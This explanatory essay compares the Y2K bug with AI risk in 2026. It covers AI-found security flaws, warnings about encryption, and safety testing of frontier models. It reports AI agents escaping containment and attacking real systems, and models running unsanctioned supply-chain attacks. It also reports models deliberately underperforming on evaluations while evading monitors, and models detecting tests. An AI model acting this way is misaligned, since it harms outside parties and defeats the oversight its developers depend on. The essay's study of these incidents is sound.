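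Some facts count against the theory that fear sells. Share prices fell during the warnings of September 2026, according to Random Lengths News, and Microsoft announced strict limits on its future models. A company that tells customers its product might kill them also gives legislators and lawyers a warning they can quote. Buccino's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. That is a reason to write the rules independently, as he wants, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

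Many of the people who warn about AI don't work for the companies that build it. Hinton began to speak out after he left Google. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" and planned to study poetry. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI in protest at advertising in ChatGPT, which is very unlikely to have been meant to promote the company. Nearly 200 economists and technology leaders issued a warning in the summer of 2026, and the US National Security Agency followed in December with one about information security. Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, whose politics differ widely, have also given warnings. A columnist in TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* expects people to laugh one day at the "Great AI Panic of the 2020s", but concedes that it is new for the loudest alarms to come from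 a technology's own makers.

People who warn about AI can have interests of their own even if they are independent of the AI companies. Marcus estimates that those who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, and politicians like attention. Their warnings therefore need to be checked against other evidence, as Y2K vendors' warnings did, but customers in 1998 had the advantage of being able to test their computers.

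### The two cases compared

| | Y2K | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the danger | Fixed and known to everyone | Unknown and disputed |
| How the harm happens | Two-digit subtraction, which anyone can check | Clear for cyberattacks, disputed for loss of control |
| Repair | Known, slow and expensive | Partial safeguards, and no agreed solution for controlling very capable AI |
| Who profits from the hazard | Nobody wanted the bug | Companies sell the abilities that make AI dangerous |
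| Who pays for prevention | Mostly the owners of the systems | Largely developers, who may lose ground to rivals |
| When the danger ends | For most systems, within months | Each new model can bring it back |

The lack of a date gives sceptics one argument, that a danger Bryan calls "perpetually 'five years away'" is very hard to disprove. It also makes precautions easier to put off, since it was the Y2K deadline that finally forced managers to act. Some people who warn about AI have now given dates. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "AI 2027" gave 2027 only as the single most likely year for human-level AI, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032. Critics will probably quote the title anyway when 2028 begins, much as Peter de Jager's critics held the headline "Doomsday 2000" against him.

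Disagreement about how AI would cause a catastrophe is a reason for less confidence in any particular forecast of doom. Buccino objects that he knows what a nuclear weapon or a pandemic does but has never read a concrete account of how AI would end civilisation. He also wrote that AI has no agency and that its risks come from human misuse, poor testing and bad incentives, a view that was harder to defend after the summer's escapes. But the uncertainty is also a reason for less confidence in reassurances. By late 1999 an engineer could test a power station and say that it would work in January, whereas nobody can yet do the equivalent for a highly capable AI system.

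The lack of an agreed repair for AI risk mainly weakens the argument of people who find Y2K encouraging. Y2K programmers succeeded because they knew what to do and only had to finish in time, but AI alignment, as Bryan puts it, "doesn't have a COBOL patch". Some specific AI threats may have a known repair. If AI can break today's encryption, for instance, organisations can change to post-quantum cryptography, which would be a job much like Y2K.

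Financial incentives also favour too little prevention. A bank that repaired its computers in the 1990s at least protected itself, whereas an AI company that holds back a model bears the cost while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called this "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Hinton thinks competition between countries makes stopping impossible. Noonan called that a rationale rather than a thought, and asked whether America would hunt children for sport if China did. But her question is about what is right, while Hinton was predicting what governments will do.

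Finally, people could judge the Y2K warnings, however hastily, on the morning of January 1, 2000. There will be no such date for AI, because a safe year with one model is little evidence that the next will be safe. Companies and researchers will therefore keep issuing warnings, many of which will be followed by nothing visible. In this respect AI is closer to tornado forecasting than to Y2K, and the risk that repeated false alarms will tire people of warnings is greater than it was for a bug that struck once.

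## The AI security warnings of 2026 and the repairs they called for

Most AI risk warnings concern what AI companies should build or release. Two warnings in 2026 were more like the Y2K warnings, because they asked organisations everywhere to repair systems they already used before anyone came to harm. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In December, American officials and eight technology companies urged everybody to replace their encryption sooner than planned, because AI companies had made discoveries that the government would not describe.

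### What Anthropic reported in April

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested for possible flaws on its own. Another copy of the model checked whether the reported flaw was real and interesting. Within about a month, Anthropic had found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity.

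One of the flaws they describe closely resembles the date bug. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, numbers the data it receives with a 32-bit counter that eventually starts again from zero. It decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. This works if the numbers are less than about 2.1 billion apart, which they always are in normal traffic. The model found that an attacker could send a number about 2.1 billion away. OpenBSD would then treat the number as coming both before one point in the data and after a later point, and would crash. The flaw was 27 years old. Unlike the date bug, which the calendar triggered when it reached 2000, this flaw causes a failure only if somebody exploits it.

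Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system and had a complete attack by the next morning. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available.

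Finding flaws had become much easier than getting them fixed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. People checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers, who then had to write and test corrections. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. That figure covers only the first weeks and doesn't show how many they had fixed by December.

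### Dash's "Y2K 2.0" and the sceptics

Three days after the announcement, the technology writer Anil Dash compared the situation with the millennium bug in *Y2K 2.0* (2026). He argued that every organisation would again have to update its systems at once, but this time nobody knew which systems were faulty or when the deadline was. He believed Y2K had passed quietly because experts around the world had done the work. The women whom the Sheffield laboratory misinformed faced real disruption, so he went too far in adding that ordinary people had not.

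Dash is right about the missing date and the missing list, and attackers make an even bigger difference. Many small firms in 2000 could leave their computers alone and repair whatever broke, but an intruder may wait quietly in a system for months, so its owner sees no failure to fix.

Starting late is also more dangerous than it was with Y2K. Countries that began their Y2K work late could use fixes others had already made. A security fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos could build attacks from flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched. Anyone slow to install a fix may therefore be in more danger after it appears than before. Dash expects that millions of devices will never get one.

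The most careful criticism came from Schneier and David Lie, who took the danger seriously. Their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that its human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but it had not published how often the model reported a flaw that did not exist. Other researchers had found that models good at detecting real bugs also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

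Anthropic mostly looked for flaws in which a program misuses the computer's memory. A standard tool can confirm these errors automatically, but not other kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues found no false alarms among the errors it confirmed in FFmpeg, a widely used video program.

Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Aisle presumably had an easier task, because it knew from Anthropic's examples that there was something to find. If its result holds more generally, Mythos was less of an advance than it seemed, and keeping it from the public offered less protection.

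In the comments under the essay, one reader called the claim that the model was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype" and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Another had not seen a flood of fixes for critical flaws and concluded that there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims. That conclusion was premature, because the announcement was only ten days old and Anthropic may wait up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details.

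Anthropic provided a way to check some of its claims later. For several unpatched flaws, it published a hash, which is a short code calculated from a document, and promised to release the document once the disclosure period ended. Changing even one word of the document would change the code, so the company couldn't invent the evidence afterwards, though a hash can't show that a flaw is serious.

### What happened between April and December

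Other organisations soon repeated the warning. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected such hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" in which to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen accused the companies of hypocrisy in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, saying they were fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Even if that is true, their warning about the attacks could still be correct.

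The most conspicuous break-ins of the summer came from the AI companies' own tests. DW reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found three in which a Claude model had broken into an organisation's systems. These incidents are good evidence that the models could hack real targets, but they don't show what criminals did with such models, which was the danger Anthropic had described in April.

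By December, AI-powered intrusions had already caused "ripples of disruption across the web", according to *'Do not ignore this'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That description is too vague to measure harm. Even a full count of attacks would be hard to interpret, because victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

### The published result of 30 November

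The December warning concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have had no previous contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. It protects web traffic, banking, private messages and software updates. Most of it uses either RSA or elliptic curves. RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes much longer, and the numbers in real use have hundreds of digits. Elliptic curves rely on a different problem and need much smaller keys.

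A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody is publicly known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography therefore uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers as well. The American standards body NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices, which are grids of points whose algebraic pattern makes the calculations faster.

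On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on this new kind of encryption. The attack is faster than earlier ones only when the numbers that define the lattice are extremely large. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps to break a key of size *n*, and a new one takes a million times *n*². For a key of size 10, the old method takes 1,024 steps and the new one 100 million. For a key of size 40, the old method takes about 1.1 trillion steps and the new one 1.6 billion.

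The actual standards are at the small end, where the new attack is much slower. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the weakest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. The group, made up of outside cryptographers who had received the results two weeks earlier, expected somebody to improve the attack soon but did not know whether this would make it any more practical. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort.

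*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for the moment, because a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data. Anthropic also said that the attack did not affect today's systems in practice, though it had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from the chief executive of a cryptocurrency company, who complained that Anthropic had scared people for no reason. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the result very significant, but asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public after a weekend of rumours.

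In one of the most explicit comparisons with Y2K, Daly wrote that this result raised the prospect of repair projects on a scale not seen since the millennium bug, and quoted a Gartner analyst who said that companies would have to rethink their systems rather than install a patch. Such projects could be needed if somebody makes the attack practical, because organisations would then have to replace the encryption they are now adopting. On the evidence of 30 November, the result was a reason to make encryption easy to change again, as the review group recommended.

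### The undisclosed findings

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use, and it called the threat significant. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both messages.

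The two statements can be reconciled, because a military network may run for decades and carry secrets that must be kept as long, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year is still serious. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thinks the advisory makes sense as advice to the owners of such networks and their suppliers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

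Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged everyone to make the change as soon as possible. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*, report that private briefings had preceded the appeal. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received one. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

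His advice was a precaution, and he gave no evidence for it. As of 4 December, the American agencies had not named an affected method or said that anyone had broken RSA. The NSA suggested larger, 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, which would be strange advice if it knew that RSA had failed at that size.

Specialists tried to work out the rest from the advisory's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted operators to find and remove that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives, so the agency might have published the same list without a new attack.

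Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports this along with Schneier's caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack needs fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack. According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, Kobeissi called the claim about 256-bit curves a hypothesis and said the warning "does not justify panic".

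NIST published a short statement on 3 December saying that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promising an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards. But Soghoian points out that NIST seemed to be discussing the lattice result and did not address the undisclosed findings. As he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

This secrecy is better justified than most of the secrecy around Y2K. A company that published a date fault in a controller helped other owners without helping attackers, so its main worry was being sued. Publishing an attack on encryption could immediately help spies and criminals. But the vague warning also did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell by nearly 14 per cent on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*.

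Companies can also prove they have a result without revealing the method. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that earlier in the year Google improved a quantum attack on elliptic curves and withheld the algorithm, but published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it had the algorithm. A similar proof for the undisclosed findings would give outsiders much better evidence than hints on social media.

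### Replacing the encryption

An organisation first has to find out where it uses encryption, which may include websites, identity cards, backup systems and equipment bought from others. It then updates or replaces the software, tests it with its partners' systems, and isolates whatever it cannot change. The work is much like the Y2K inventory, and many organisations are again starting from very little. A specialist at Orange Business told The Korea Times that most still have no budget for it and do not fully know where they use cryptography. According to Daly, only about 15 per cent of the companies working with Gartner have set money aside and begun.

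Some of the work is well advanced. Cloudflare says 73 per cent of the connections it receives from browsers use post-quantum encryption, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). But those connections still use the old methods to prove that a website is genuine. Equipment can be harder to change than a website, because the code that checks its software updates may be built into the hardware.

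The repair is therefore known, as it was with Y2K, but it is less certain to work. A programmer who widened a date field could be sure that the program would place 2000 after 1999, but nobody can prove that a lattice problem is hard. We know only that people and machines have so far failed to solve it. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. The review group encourages hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

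Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told The Korea Times that the change could cost a total of 2.5 to 5 per cent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Like the Y2K forecasts, this estimate comes from a consultancy and was made before most of the work had begun.

The biggest contrast with Y2K is the lack of a common deadline:

| Who | What they should finish | By |
|---|---|---|
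| Cloudflare | All its products and the systems behind them | 2027 |
| US federal contractors | Compliance with the post-quantum standards | End of 2030 |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Agreeing keys | 2030 |
| British organisations with critical systems or valuable data | Their highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| US high-value and high-impact systems | Digital signatures | 2031 |
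| US federal agencies | The whole change | 2035 |

The American dates come from an order that President Trump signed in June, and NIST's new timetable may overtake some of them. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* explains that the company had already brought its target forward to 2029 in April, after research on quantum computers. On 3 December Cloudflare brought it forward again, to 2027. Organisations with different dates still have to exchange data, so one that finishes early may have to keep accepting the old encryption from partners that are not ready. A NIST cryptographer told The Korea Times that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 15 years.

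For some data, the effective deadline has already passed. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them when they can. A medical record that must stay private for 20 years is at risk if somebody records it in 2026 and the encryption fails before 2046. The date bug affected mortgage software decades early for a similar reason, but banks could correct their programs and rerun the calculations, while nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a spy already has.

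Soghoian fears a "Y2K-style upgrade" done in a rush, without the years of planning and testing that preceded 2000. The Y2K record supports him, since a hurried replacement nearly ruined an Australian utility and a faulty repair disabled the Pentagon's satellite processing. But waiting for a full explanation would also use up planning time. Making an inventory is the safest immediate step, because it cannot crash anything and is useful whichever method turns out to be weak.

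### What a quiet outcome would show

If 2027 passes without a wave of attacks on the software that Mythos examined, developers may have corrected the flaws in time, criminals may not have had a good enough model, or the flaws may have been harder to use than Anthropic thought. A quiet year would not show which explanation was right. Researchers can still confirm that the flaws were real by installing an old version of OpenBSD and crashing it, just as testers could confirm the year 2000 bug by setting an unrepaired computer's clock forward. But they can't find out how many attackers would have discovered the same flaws on their own.

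Years without an attack would be almost no evidence about the lattice result, because Anthropic and the outside reviewers said from the start that nobody could use it against today's standards. Their warning could look wrong only if somebody broke those standards soon.

With the undisclosed findings, it would be hard even to tell whether anything had gone wrong. On 1 January 2000, people could see that the lights were on. A foreign intelligence service that learned to read other countries' messages would tell nobody, and the messages would still arrive normally. Years without a known break-in could therefore mean that nobody can defeat the encryption or that somebody has been reading the messages all along.

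Mathematicians could still find out whether the weakness was real. Prince implied that the techniques will eventually become public, and once they do, anyone with the right training can check whether they would have worked against the old encryption, even if no bank still uses it. That check would not show whether an attacker would have found the weakness before the banks replaced the encryption.

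## How anyone could tell that AI precautions had worked

Y2K testers could set clocks forward to check both that a fault was real and that its repair worked. Researchers can do something similar with an AI model by switching off its safeguards and recording what it does. But an AI model, unlike a payroll program with its clock set forward, may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test.

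### Testing a model with its safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. The testers switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking to see what the model would attempt without them.

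In 29.2 per cent of UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its targets were outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 fewer times. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, adds that Astra often asked for permission first. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the rate depends partly on how AISI set up the test.

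These results are good evidence that Astra needs safeguards for this kind of work, but poor evidence of how often it would attack anyone in ordinary use, since the public version has filters and few people ask it to do a hacking exercise. AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

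In December, AISI published a test of ability rather than inclination, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run cost $168. The filters were off again, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

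The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

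A test without safeguards is only half of what the Y2K testers did. AISI's results don't show how many of Astra's attacks OpenAI's filters would have stopped. For two simpler precautions, however, researchers have measured behaviour both with and without them. AISI reran the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, this time telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in realistic workplace software, in which OpenAI gave models written rules on when to get the user's approval:

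| Precaution | Model | Bad outcomes without it | Bad outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer limits on the task | GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 50 runs (52%) | 4 of 49 runs (8%) |
| Rules on asking for approval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Rules on asking for approval | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The plainer limits clearly helped, but 4 attacks in 49 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 20 per cent. Some of the drop may also be chance, because scenarios chosen for their high rates tend to give lower ones when rerun. The approval rules more than halved Sol's bad outcomes but made little difference to Astra's, which were already few. Neither comparison covers people who misuse a model on purpose.

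### When two tests disagree

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut outside the assigned task. At its highest effort setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised limits. AISI then found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as Sol.

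Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI designed its test around the kind of problem that had led to the attack. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. A developer can correct the failure it knows about and miss a related one, just as a program that passed a test for 1 January 2000 could still fail on 29 February.

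OpenAI also warns that seeing no attacks does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. A rough statistical rule is that if a test finds no failures in *n* independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a hypothetical test of 300 runs, that limit is 1 per cent. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, there could be up to 10,000 failures a day. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is the hardest part to check.

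### Precautions that failed in public

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on closed-off test environments alone to contain very capable models.

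AISI describes a similar failure of its own later that month, when it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Because the targets were real, the September results are harder to dismiss as play-acting.

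Y2K repairs mainly had to get systems through one midnight, while AI precautions have to work every day. Some of these precautions fail on a small scale, when people can still study the failure. If an AI system escapes its containment, for example, the escape shows that the containment was guarding against a real risk and where it was weak.

A recorded incident also gives a developer a way to test a repair. OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity with its new monitoring, which alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is the closest anyone has come to an AI version of the year 2000 tests that set computers' clocks forward. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident whose details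 it already knew, and the next escape may look different.

Counting incidents is a poor way to judge precautions. A rise could mean that the precautions have got worse, that more people are using agents, or that companies have become better at noticing incidents. The count also omits failures that nobody detects or discloses. Even an alarming break-in at a website is not evidence that AI could end civilisation.

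Some AI precautions, like the repair of payroll systems before 2000, leave little evidence that they prevented anything. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits, according to the company's head of safety systems (quoted in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). If the cancellation prevented any harm, nobody will see it. Hardly anyone in 1999 kept an unrepaired copy of a system to compare with the repaired one, but OpenAI could make a similar comparison by letting outside researchers run the withheld model and a released one through the same simulations and publish both failure rates.

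### A biology trial that gave less cause for alarm

A good test can also show that a danger is smaller than people feared. Many warnings about AI concern beginners using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The participants tried laboratory tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus.

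Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

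This is a much fairer comparison than Italy was for Y2K, because participants were randomly assigned to get the AI or not. The main weakness is that they used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by the time of the December warnings, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested beginners, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

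### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. With a safety case, the developer has to show why a disaster is unlikely instead of waiting for critics to show that one is coming.

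The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it cannot do the harm. AISI published a template for this argument in November 2024, with hacking as the example. OpenAI can no longer argue this way about Astra, which it has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI now has to argue that the model will behave well and that the safeguards will work if it doesn't. Both claims are harder to prove than a lack of ability.

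On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Its guidelines would have developers keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover models in use within the company or by the public.

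By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and again before public release. It names its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers. Outsiders can't judge the arguments in these safety cases from the announcement alone. OpenAI could publish the cases with the security details removed, so that others could look for gaps.

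Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a different check in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", saying the company would let third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see training and internal tests, where the July escape began. AISI's December results are useful outside evidence, but they do not fulfil that promise, because in 2024 AISI was already testing both companies' models before release. The value of embedded evaluators will depend largely on whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes.

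### Warnings that can turn out wrong

Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The forecast was easy to check, and it proved wrong within the year. One mistake is little evidence about AISI's judgement in general, but here AISI underestimated what AI could do, which does not fit the suspicion that official testers always exaggerate.

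Warnings about harm are harder to check because people act on them. A useful warning would name the harm, the date and the probability, and explain how the probability changes if people take precautions. Here is an invented example, dated January 2027:

> If developers contain their agents as they did in June 2026, there is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI agent acting outside its instructions will stop a hospital, bank or power company from serving at least 100,000 people for a full day. The chance is 10 per cent if the five largest developers all train their models without live internet access and monitor every agent. In AISI's simulations without safeguards, the most capable model of 2027 will attack forbidden targets in at least 20 per cent of runs.

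If the developers take the precautions and nothing happens, readers will learn almost nothing about whether the forecaster was right, just as people learned almost nothing about whether the Y2K warnings were right when the year 2000 began quietly.

The forecast about the simulations is more useful because a test can settle it before anyone is harmed. Suppose the forecaster thought the predicted result 80 per cent likely, a sceptic thought it 20 per cent likely, and a reader was undecided between them. The reader's belief in the forecaster would rise from 50 to 80 per cent if the result occurred and fall to 20 per cent if it did not.

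The forecaster should define the conditions as carefully as the probabilities. If four of the five developers take the precautions and the fifth does not, neither the 30 per cent forecast nor the 10 per cent forecast applies, so the forecaster should name somebody in advance to decide which condition was met. Someone who publishes many such forecasts can also build a record. About one in ten of the events they call 10 per cent likely should happen.

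### No second world to compare

None of these methods can directly test a warning about extinction or permanent loss of control. Y2K researchers could at least make imperfect comparisons with Italy and small firms. AI researchers cannot observe a world in which everyone skipped the precautions, and even a country that did nothing would benefit from safeguards that American companies built into their models.

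Researchers can still test some of the steps toward such a disaster. They can check whether a model can break into a well-defended network, whether it tries to, and whether monitoring catches it. But somebody then has to argue how those steps would add up to a catastrophe, and people disagree most about that part.

A model's behaviour in a test may also be misleading. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed-off environments had worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a simulation might look more dangerous than it is if it attacks because nobody can get hurt, or safer than it is if it behaves well because it expects to be graded.

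OpenAI has found that the second possibility is more than theoretical. When told to do badly in evaluations, Astra could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors in most of these tests, so the results show what it can do rather than what it usually does. Even so, the results make a clean test less reassuring for an AI model than for a payroll program.

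Real incidents can partly make up for this, because they show what agents did when the targets were real. AISI based its September simulations on such incidents and thinks it can greatly expand the method. But the method cannot find a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown, a problem AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question".
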